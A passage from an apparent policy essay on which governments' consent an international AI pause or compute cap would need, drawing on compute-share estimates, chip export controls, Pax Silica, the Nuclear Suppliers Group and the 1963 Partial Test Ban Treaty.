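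Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider went on to more dangerous research, the penalties would rise through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. They would act together to spread any retaliation among them. The drafters hope that the incentives will eventually reverse, because each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining and neither would want to be the last one outside.

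A critic of the plan objected that the United States could use threats or offers to make early defection attractive to members one at a time, rather than retaliate against all of them equally. China has its own ways of doing the same. If either government thought superintelligence was two to five years away, it might also accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage.

One of the drafters conceded that the first version didn't address pressure on individual members. He suggested very heavy penalties for defecting, but thought the coalition would hold only if its governments were deeply convinced of the danger, and that members with more superficial motives would be easy to pull away.

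Heavy penalties would make a cautious government less willing to join, so participation depends a lot on whether governments are convinced of the dangers. According to the Stanford workshop's account, most middle powers worry far more about dependence than about rogue AI, which suggests that they aren't convinced of that threat. But the drafter, in reply, also counted permanent American or Chinese domination among the dangers, and governments that watched Fable 5 disappear overnight may already take that danger seriously.

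A sovereign program could help here, in a way that neither hypothesis anticipates. Washington's easiest threat against a member would be to cut off its models, and a country with a decent model of its own has less to fear. (A downloaded open-weight model would offer much of the same protection.)

Forethought, a research organisation, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It thinks superintelligence will probably come from American companies, and that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should use America's need for their help against China to bargain for a share of American success. A government can hardly follow both plans, because once it has traded away its cooperation, it has little left to threaten Washington with.

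### What each program adds to coverage

One measure of a treaty's coverage is the share of the world's compute that its members hold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has the newest figures, estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An agreement between those two countries would therefore cover about 82 per cent of that compute.

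| Parties | Compute covered | Vetoes under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 1 |
| United States and China | 82% | 2 |
| Those two and India | about 84% | 3 |
| Those three and the European Union, as one party | under 89% | 4 |
| Those three and the Union's 27 members, separately | under 89% | 30 |

India's 1.6 per cent comes from an explainer by the Indian news outlet ABP Live, which doesn't give its source. The Union's figure of under 5 per cent comes from NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* and uses an older count, so the last three rows are rough.

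China's share depends heavily on the method. China has about 18 per cent of AI chips by number, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, but many of them are slow. Epoch AI put the country at 15 per cent of the performance of large clusters in May 2025 and the United States at about three-quarters, which would raise their joint share to 90 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate for those is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's compute. The US Federal Reserve (2026) also treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds. Any uncounted Chinese chips would make the two-country share larger, so the case for starting with those two doesn't depend on the exact number.

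The rest of the world is not catching up. The United States took 78 per cent of the new compute in the first half of 2026, according to ABP Live. Training compute is even more concentrated, with the two countries accounting for nearly all of the estimated total in a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Now suppose a country with 1 per cent of the world's compute wants to join. Under unanimity its veto is as strong as America's, but coverage rises only from 82 to 83 per cent. If a treaty's value were proportional to its coverage C, then giving a veto to a newcomer with share s would be worthwhile only if the chance of its agreeing was greater than

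C / (C + s).

The newcomer with 1 per cent would have to be more than 82/83, or 98.8 per cent, likely to agree to be worth adding, so a government that was 95 per cent likely to agree would still be a bad addition. The threshold is 94 per cent for a party with 5 per cent, and 88 per cent for China joining a treaty that covered only the United States. By this measure, it is sensible to let small programs join but not to wait for them.

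### When a small program has to be included

Coverage of 83 per cent gives little assurance if the other 17 per cent is enough to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that the danger from hidden chips depends on their number, not their share of the total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so 1 per cent is 171,000. The next table gives the number of H100-equivalents needed to finish a training run in 90 days, on MIRI's optimistic assumption that the chips calculate at low precision and reach half their theoretical speed.

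| Training run (operations) | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 130 | 0.0008% |
| 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 0.008% |
| 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 0.08% |
| 10²⁷ | 130,000 | 0.8% |

The country with 1 per cent could complete any of these runs if it used all its chips, though this would be difficult in practice because the chips would belong to many owners and most would be busy serving customers. But many countries could break MIRI's cap with 130 H100s, which cost only about $4 million at 2025 prices. Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ would take about $4 billion worth of chips. A lower cap therefore requires a larger number of governments to either accept it or go without chips.

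An outsider that breaks a cap doesn't always have a practical veto, though. If its model is far behind those the members already have, they have little reason to abandon the treaty. In a pause, its veto depends on whether it can catch up before the pause ends. If it keeps its pace while the leaders stand still, catching up takes about as long as its current lag.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, without enforcement elsewhere, it would probably take a couple of years for another country to catch up. France's sixteen-month lag fits that estimate fairly well. France could therefore be left out of a six-month pause, but it would be hard to leave out of a two-year one, and a pause of decades would need to include or restrain everybody with enough chips. The lag is only a rough guide,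 because followers copy much of what the leaders do. They would probably slow down once there was nothing new to copy, unless frustrated researchers from the halted laboratories joined them.

A state's consent can also become necessary because it hosts other people's training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many are available over the cloud. NDTV reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has legally used 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

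Malaysia isn't among the ten countries usually discussed as having national programs, but a treaty might need its consent more than Switzerland's. MIRI's draft tries to avoid needing such consent by forbidding members' citizens and companies from taking part in banned research anywhere, which would work only as far as members can police their companies abroad. The number of countries that could host such research is also growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 per cent of the world's compute, more than twice Europe's share.

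Publishing a model's weights can give a small program more influence than its chip count would suggest, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall the powerful models already released, so their draft only forbids training them further beyond 10²³ operations. But publication matters only if the model is better than what people can already download. The best open models are close enough to the frontier that a program sixteen months behind it would add nothing dangerous by publishing. If the Chinese laboratories stopped releasing weights under a treaty, such a program might in time become the world's best public source of them.

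The last route doesn't require the program to do anything. As training methods improve, the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After t years, a model that needed C operations needs only

C / 3ᵗ.

A country with a tenth of the necessary chips would have enough in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in just over four. The run in the table above that needs 130,000 H100s would need about 1,600 after four years. A single invention can reduce the required compute faster than the trend does. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

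This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training, and is a serious problem for any treaty that covers only chips. But the threefold rate comes from a field that includes the American and Chinese laboratories, and progress would presumably slow if they stopped. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. A treaty that lasted a few years could probably leave such a state out, but one meant to last for decades couldn't unless it kept lowering its thresholds, which would give more countries something to lose each time.

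### Several programs as one party

Pooling national programs would reduce the number of parties without excluding any country. Suppose five countries, each with 1 per cent of compute, join the United States and China in a treaty. The treaty covers 87 per cent of compute whether the five join separately or as one joint program. If each party agrees independently with probability 0.9, as assumed earlier, the chance of a treaty is 48 per cent with seven parties and 73 per cent with three.

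The gain depends on how the pool makes decisions. Governments that share a laboratory don't have to share a foreign policy, and each could still refuse to sign. Even if they agreed to negotiate as one, a unanimity rule would let any member veto the pool's position. Suppose the five governments' ideal caps are 70, 75, 80, 90 and 95, on the scale where 100 means no limit. If all five must approve, the pool can't accept a cap below 90, the same limit the most reluctant member would set alone. If three are enough, it can accept any cap above 60. A pool helps only if its members give up some of their power to refuse, and many governments are building national models because they don't want to depend on anyone else.

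Pooling may also combine several programs that are too small to matter to an agreement into one that does matter. With 5 per cent of the world's compute, the joint program would have about 855,000 H100-equivalents and could in theory finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two weeks. Europe has about that share, although American cloud companies own some of the chips there. After the Fable 5 shutdown, some Europeans called for an "Airbus moment" to produce a laboratory that can compete with the leaders. If it succeeded, a treaty between Washington and Beijing that could once have gone ahead without France or Germany would need the consent of their joint laboratory's owners.

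A joint program that included the United States and China would avoid that problem, since the leaders would no longer be racing each other. Scher and colleagues reject a joint global project as a substitute for a halt because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, whoever builds it. They suggest a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the halt later. The two leading powers would therefore have to reach a political agreement before starting a joint project.

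## Chip supply controls as a substitute for wide consent

A government that refuses to sign an AI treaty still has to buy chips, and only a few countries make the processors, memory and chipmaking machines that advanced AI depends on. None of them makes everything. A treaty that limited supply would need those countries' consent, but not that of most governments that fund national models. MIRI's draft treaty relies on such limits to deal with holdouts. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have already restricted supply to China, though they wanted to hold back its military technology rather than limit AI everywhere.

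### From a design to a finished chip

An AI chip begins as a design, a set of files showing where tens of billions of transistors go. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips on sale, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips.

The factory builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch material away or deposit more. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and come from ASML and Japan's Nikon.

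The processor needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory. This memory consists of stacks of chips beside the processor. In the last step, packaging, a company joins the processor and memory on a shared base.

| Stage | Leading firms | States that control it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Huawei | United States; China |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon, Canon | Netherlands; Japan |
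| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung; Intel; SMIC | Taiwan; South Korea; United States; China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE; Amkor | Taiwan; United States |

Making a chip takes a willing supplier at every stage, but preventing it takes the refusal of all the suppliers at just one. Suppose nᵢ states can supply stage i. For a country that can't do any of the work itself, the number of consents needed to deny it new chips is

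min(n₁, n₂, n₃, …).

Restricting sales of EUV machines requires only one government, because the Netherlands can block the sales alone. Germany could also stop them, since the German company Zeiss makes the machines' mirrors, but its agreement isn't needed.

The formula does not account for time. A ban on chipmaking machines needs the consent of very few states, but it may take years to have much effect because existing factories keep running. A ban on finished chips works as soon as deliveries stop, but it requires more states to cooperate.

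### The 2023 equipment arrangement

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted alone at first, partly because Chinese companies were buying machines as fast as they could. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why it soon needed partners. The American rules covered eleven types of machine for which no foreign substitute existed. China would probably have needed decades to replace them on its own, but could have recovered in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

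Dutch and Japanese companies had a reason to provide that help. They had found competing with the Americans in these machines unprofitable, but once the Americans were gone, they would have had the Chinese market to themselves. This is Barrett's free-rider problem in a group of three, where the last supplier still selling earns more because the others have stopped.

Washington therefore asked that Dutch and Japanese companies not replace the missing American machines, and that they stop selling China advanced lithography machines. The two countries had over 99 per cent of the world market for the main types of lithography machine in 2019. Fortune (2023) reported that President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, led the talks, and that the White House wouldn't say whether they had produced a deal. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal".

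| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands blocks EUV sales to China, under American pressure |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts chips and equipment alone |
| January 2023 | The three governments reach an understanding in Washington |
| March 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan announce new controls |
| July 2023 | Japan's controls take effect |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands begins to require licences for some DUV machines |
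| September 2024 | The Netherlands extends the requirement to more types |

The understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands took less than four months, and all three countries' rules were in force within eleven. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment, including machines for etching, deposition and lithography, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. The Dutch rules were narrower. The Dutch minister cited national security in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), and her successor did the same in its *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). When announcing the 2023 controls, neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target or mentioned an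 agreement with the United States.

Governments usually coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decides by consensus and includes Russia. The three suppliers used their national laws instead. If each state independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, as in the earlier examples, the chance that all would agree would be 73 per cent for three states and about 1 per cent for 42. The real odds in the larger group were probably worse, because Russia had little reason to help.

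After the 2019 block, Chinese chipmakers switched to the older DUV equipment that they could still buy. Their purchases from 2024 to early 2026 came to over $13 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and they probably have more than 300 of these machines running. By exposing each wafer several times, they can make advanced chips on these machines, at a higher cost and with more defects. Huawei gets its Ascend AI chips this way. The consent of three governments was enough to keep the best machines out of China, but their controls came too late and covered too few types of machine to prevent a Chinese AI chip industry.

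### Whose consent a supply limit would need

China makes its own chips but needs foreign machines to do so. France, India and Saudi Arabia buy finished chips, so limiting their supply depends on the companies that can sell to them. At present those are American companies and, on a much smaller scale, Huawei. If the United States limited sales and China didn't, a country cut off from American chips could turn to Huawei. Chinese companies have few chips to spare while demand at home is growing, but a treaty meant to last for decades couldn't count on that shortage continuing.

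A cautious drafter would therefore want the consent of six governments: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Only Japan and South Korea are also among the ten countries usually discussed as having national programs. The other eight, including France and Switzerland, would not need to consent. If each government independently has a 90 per cent chance of consenting, the chance that all six do is 53 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the two leading powers and all ten program owners.

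American law can reduce the number further. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, and Taiwan publicly agreed to support the rule's use in the 2022 controls. A country might try to design its own chip and order it from a foreign factory. To prevent this, factories and packaging firms must presume under American rules that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 leaves them fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

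The United States can't always replace consent with law, though. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress since April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they didn't, the United States could claim jurisdiction over their machines that contain American technology. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch government has formally rejected the bill. If it passed, complying could also expose ASML to heavy penalties under Chinese decrees adopted in 2026, which target foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

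The United States needed Dutch consent even though the Netherlands has no leading national model, which is evidence against the veto hypothesis, at least for agreements that work through hardware. Japan does have a program, but the United States approached Japan because of companies like Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

China also has a chokepoint, because in 2026 its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was suspended but not abolished. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes the suspension as close to expiry that November, with Beijing threatening countermeasures against new American chip rules. A supply limit aimed at China therefore needs suppliers who will accept retaliation, which is close to needing China's consent.

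### Chips that a supply limit can't reach

Supply controls affect the next chip, not the ones already installed. On the estimates given earlier, India has about 270,000 H100-equivalents and the European Union up to 855,000. A training run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 130,000 for 90 days. A complete halt to deliveries would therefore come too late to make Indian or European consent unnecessary for a cap at that level, unless the American companies that own many of the chips enforced it. ASML's machines are different, because they need spare parts and software updates, so a supplier keeps some control after the sale. (Critics of the MATCH Act warn that Chinese engineers would respond by taking the machines apart and copying them.)

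The problem gets worse each year because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Suppose a country gets no new chips and loses a fifth of its old ones every year, while the compute needed falls threefold annually. Its remaining chips can then do 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times as much each year, or about fourteen times as much after three years. The country still falls behind if the leaders are racing ahead. Under a pause it would gain on them, though probably more slowly than this. Supply controls are therefore better at keeping an outsider behind leaders who keep advancing than at holding it below a fixed limit.

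Smuggling weakens them too. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's middle estimate would be enough for five of those 10²⁷ runs at once.

Renting computing time was a bigger gap in the controls, and companies thought it was legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips once Chinese companies could no longer buy them directly. Data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule requires an American licence for anyone who knowingly supplies chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power. It also requires a licence to export advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The same rule formally withdrew the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of 2025. The US Commerce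 Department now claims that its older rules already prohibited such rentals.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A data centre abroad that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a new authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Washington is trying to control training runs in Malaysia by regulating the data-centre owners, without an agreement with the Malaysian government. Its success depends on how well those owners check their customers, unless the chips can one day report how they are used.

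The threshold is high for enforcing MIRI's cap. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One H100 has a little under 16,000 units, so a Chinese company could rent about 760 of them in one data centre without triggering the requirement. On MIRI's optimistic assumptions, those chips could train a model like DeepSeek-V3, at three times MIRI's limit, in about six weeks.

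### The H200 sales

A supply limit lasts only as long as each necessary supplier supports it. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Dutch and Japanese governments had spent nearly three years restricting the machines that make such chips, but the US government didn't need their permission to allow sales of the chips themselves.

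The formal rule followed in January 2026. Officials would review each application, and sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The chips also had to pass independent tests in the United States and incurred a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers.

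Then Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors, held up the imports. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips under Chinese import licences arrived in August, when Chinese-made chips already led the country's market (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. They made up roughly 3.5 per cent of the world's AI compute and would have increased China's stock by about a third.

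On 17 November, Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, although it had sold $2.4 billion worth of them and related products there in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. For most of 2026, then, China's own restriction limited H200 sales there more than US controls did. A threat to withhold chips is much weaker against a government that is already refusing them, and China's restriction is meant to weaken future threats further.

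### Pax Silica and its condition

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a standing club of AI suppliers. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the seven governments that signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The group had 24 members by June 2026, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. Taiwan takes part without signing. Members say they will cooperate on supply chains, from minerals to finished models, but Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration doesn't appear to bind them as a treaty would.

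On 15 November 2026, ten participants went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The ten were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, called protecting them "a shared endeavor", and planned working groups. The declaration sets no limit on chips or training. Neither the Netherlands, which has the only maker of EUV machines, nor Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories, signed it.

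A club of 24 could easily have too many vetoes if it ever made binding decisions by consensus. But a limit on chips requires agreement only from the few members that could reopen the supply chain by leaving. Those members can act without the rest, as they did in 2023.

Pax Silica's condition on membership is a more serious obstacle to a global limit. The State Department says that countries can't be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The obvious rival is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. Business Standard reports that Kazakhstan joined both groups within about three weeks, and that Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, is considering joining the Chinese one. If Washington enforced the condition, it would push some countries towards China, the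 only other large potential supplier of AI chips, and a limit on supply would depend more on China's cooperation.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Western nuclear exporters faced a similar choice in the 1970s and included the Soviet Union, their main rival. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met secretly in London to agree on common export rules. The group included France, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so was not bound by it. It also included both superpowers, so a buyer refused by one could not simply turn to the other.

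The seven founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on export rules, but not strict ones. Several wanted to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. France and West Germany objected, so the group's 1978 guidelines required inspections only for the exported items and what was produced from them. As in Tsebelis' theory, the least willing suppliers set the limit. The group adopted the stricter rule in 1992, when it had more than twenty members. Learning how far Iraq's secret weapons program had advanced had made the members more willing to accept the rule, and this mattered more than the increase in their number.

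The Nuclear Suppliers Group kept growing because each new exporter was a possible alternative source. By 2008 it had 45 members, each with a veto. That year the United States asked for an exception to let members engage in nuclear trade with India, which had nuclear weapons and kept some of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors. A first meeting in August failed to reach agreement. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance, though several of them exported almost nothing that India needed. They gave way in September, after heavy American lobbying and an Indian statement reaffirming its halt to nuclear testing.

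A supplier club can also struggle to agree when many parties must consent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had this problem because it gave vetoes to states that weren't important suppliers. Six of them delayed the group's exception for India but couldn't prevent it. A strong state's veto lasted longer. In 2016, China, a member since 2004, blocked India's bid to join the group.

Consensus also protected the group's existing rules, since the United States needed the agreement of 44 other governments to relax one. An AI chip club would benefit less from this protection. Nuclear rules stay mostly effective if nobody changes them, but chip limits can become outdated, and a single veto could then keep them in place, as it can in MIRI's Council.

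The nuclear rules also depended on how each member licensed its own exports. Russia sold India reactor fuel in 2001 although most other members objected, and China kept building reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an earlier agreement allowed it. A target of the controls can also become a supplier, as Pakistan did. France cancelled the sale of a plutonium plant to Pakistan in 1978, but Pakistan was already enriching uranium with designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

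### Whether chip suppliers will multiply

The number of nuclear suppliers grew as the technology aged, but fewer companies now compete at the most difficult stages of chipmaking because the cost of keeping up keeps rising. Governments are paying to reverse this, with Japan backing a new chipmaker, Rapidus, and the European Union subsidising factories. But even if a dozen new countries started making chips, the Netherlands and Japan together could still deny all of them advanced lithography. The new factories would increase the number of countries whose consent is needed for supply controls only if they could get their machines elsewhere.

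If a Chinese company made good lithography machines and exported them, China would immediately join the countries whose consent chip supply controls depend on. In early 2023, CSIS estimated that the leading Chinese manufacturer was more than fifteen years behind its Dutch and Japanese competitors. The controls have since given China a strong reason to close the gap, as its foreign minister warned Japan that spring. If it succeeds, China, which the current controls were designed to restrain, will become the supplier whose consent matters most for restraining other countries.

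## The 1963 test ban and the claim that a program earns a seat

Taiwan and the Netherlands would have influence over an AI limit because other countries need what they make. Advocates of national models argue that building its own AI would also give a country a say when governments write the rules. *Sovereign AI is the new nuclear superpower*, an essay by the venture capital firm ACME, makes this argument most bluntly. It urges South Korea to seek "a seat at the AI superpower table" and warns that countries outside the AI and nuclear clubs have to accept terms set by others.

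The nuclear comparison can be checked against the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated in 1963. The treaty prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Britain had a small arsenal and a place in the talks. France had tested its first bomb three years earlier, China was about a year away from its own, and both refused to sign.

### A seat at the talks and secure access to AI

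*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) makes a more careful argument. A government with no computing capacity of its own can pass rules for foreign AI companies, but its suppliers can withdraw their services just when the rules matter most. If it shared enough compute with other countries to keep essential services running, it could withstand a cut-off and negotiate the terms for restoring service. The paper reports that Washington gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice of the Fable 5 restriction.

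The same reasoning applies to treaty talks, since a state that can survive losing foreign AI can more easily reject a bad draft. But García-Herrero and Dutta recommend only a minimal, pooled reserve of compute, far less than a national frontier program. The investor Anirudh Suri wants India, France and Japan to build AI together so they can threaten to switch suppliers. Yet in *Digital swing states*, published in the Hindustan Times, he says such a bloc could also shape the industry through common standards "without necessarily owning the most GPUs", the chips that run AI.

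The best argument for owning a true frontier system is that a country may otherwise be denied access to one. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) considers a scenario in which the best AI gives its owners a decisive military and economic lead, and no ally can rely on Washington to share it. A country would then have to own a frontier system or be at the mercy of those that do. Leicht would still prefer access deals if they can be made reliable. He thinks no middle power could pay for a frontier project alone, and suggests the European Union, Canada and Australia as a first coalition.

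Secure access to AI and a seat at treaty talks are easy to confuse because the same laboratory might provide both. A country that downloads a good open-weight model has some secure access, but nobody has to invite it to the talks. A state could also help write a treaty while renting all its AI from abroad. Forethought advises middle powers against building frontier models, but still thinks they could use their chips and alliances to press the United States and China to pause.

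A government's reason for building a frontier model matters most when somebody proposes a limit. A government that built one to gain a seat at the talks has what it wanted once they begin, and can trade away some of its program. If it built the model because it trusts no supplier, a limit threatens the program's whole purpose.

### Why a complete test ban failed

The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American records with a history of the talks. The radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world. In late 1958 the three governments stopped testing and began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva.

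Underground tests were the hardest to verify because they can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States also wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union first demanded a veto over these visits. After it dropped that demand, the two sides argued over how many visits to allow each year.

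In the early 1960s the usual American figure was 20 inspections a year, enough to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If five of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, their chance of reaching at least one test would have been 68 per cent with 20 visits, 31 per cent with seven, and 14 per cent with three.

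By March 1963, the West wanted seven inspections and the Soviets offered three. The chance of catching a secret test was better than these numbers suggest, since intelligence would have guided the inspectors and better instruments had reduced the number of unidentified tremors. In *Letter from President Kennedy to Macmillan, July 27*, Kennedy accepted that the new data might allow changes to the Western proposals, but not that inspections could be dropped altogether. He was later willing to consider six visits, or even five, if the Soviets agreed on how inspectors would work.

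Both sides saw more at stake in inspections than catching secret tests. President Eisenhower had seen inspectors as a way to open up Soviet society, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. The American case for inspections also rested partly on an Air Force overestimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes, an error that took years to find because the analysis was so secret. At home, Kennedy needed the Senate's approval for a treaty, and his military chiefs wanted to keep testing.

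France and China had little to do with this failure. Only three governments were negotiating, and a dispute between the two with the largest arsenals stopped them. Having so few parties didn't make the most ambitious version of the treaty achievable.

### What the three governments agreed instead

Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, but Khrushchev rejected a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. The final talks in Moscow then took less than two weeks. Andrei Gromyko for the Soviet Union, Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain initialled the text on 25 July, according to Hansard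 (1963), the record of the British parliament.

Only those three governments had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect, and each could veto later amendments. The Soviet draft had also named France as an original signatory, which could have given President Charles de Gaulle a veto. The negotiators avoided this by removing France from the list. According to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, Khrushchev agreed to the removal once Harriman accepted that it was important for the French to join later.

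The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and 108 countries eventually signed it. It did much less to slow the arms race. Underground tests cost more, but the superpowers could afford them, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine.

### The refusals of France and China

France's objections predated the treaty. France had exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. In July 1961, its foreign minister said in a telegram to the French ambassador in Washington that France couldn't consider a test halt unless existing nuclear stocks were converted to peaceful use (Couve de Murville, 1961, *M. Couve de Murville, ministre des Affaires étrangères, à M. Alphand*). France gave the same answer two years later when New Zealand protested against its planned Pacific tests, arguing that a test halt without disarmament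 would leave the other powers armed (New Zealand Press Association, *France “Courteous But Firm” On Test Ban*).

De Gaulle announced his refusal on 29 July 1963. Time's *Cold War* reports that he thought the treaty harmless to everyone, and that he said France would lose control of its own security if it gave up its nuclear force. He also objected to talks between the "Anglo-Saxons" and the Soviets without the Europeans. On another occasion, according to Time's *France*, he mocked the many countries that had signed without any means of testing, saying it was a little like asking someone not to swim across the Channel.

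China had warned Moscow not to accept obligations on its behalf. A document in the Wilson Center's archive records one of China's main complaints, that the nuclear powers wanted to "manacle" it before it could make a bomb. China proposed a conference of heads of government to abolish nuclear weapons, while de Gaulle proposed four-power talks on dismantling the missiles and aircraft that carried them. Neither proposal had much chance, but they allowed China and France to refuse a test ban without opposing disarmament.

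China's suspicion was largely correct. Stopping or isolating its program was one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting the treaty, and he told Harriman to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. As early as 1958, American officials had thought the Soviets probably saw a test ban as an easy way to keep a fourth country from getting the bomb.

China exploded its first device in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that the White House had meant to reconsider the treaty if a Chinese test seemed close, but the United States stayed in the treaty. Neither China nor France, both outside the treaty, had a practical veto over it, partly because the superpowers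 could keep improving their weapons through underground tests. An AI pause would give the leading laboratories no similar way to keep improving their systems, so outsiders would be harder to ignore.

### The American offer to France

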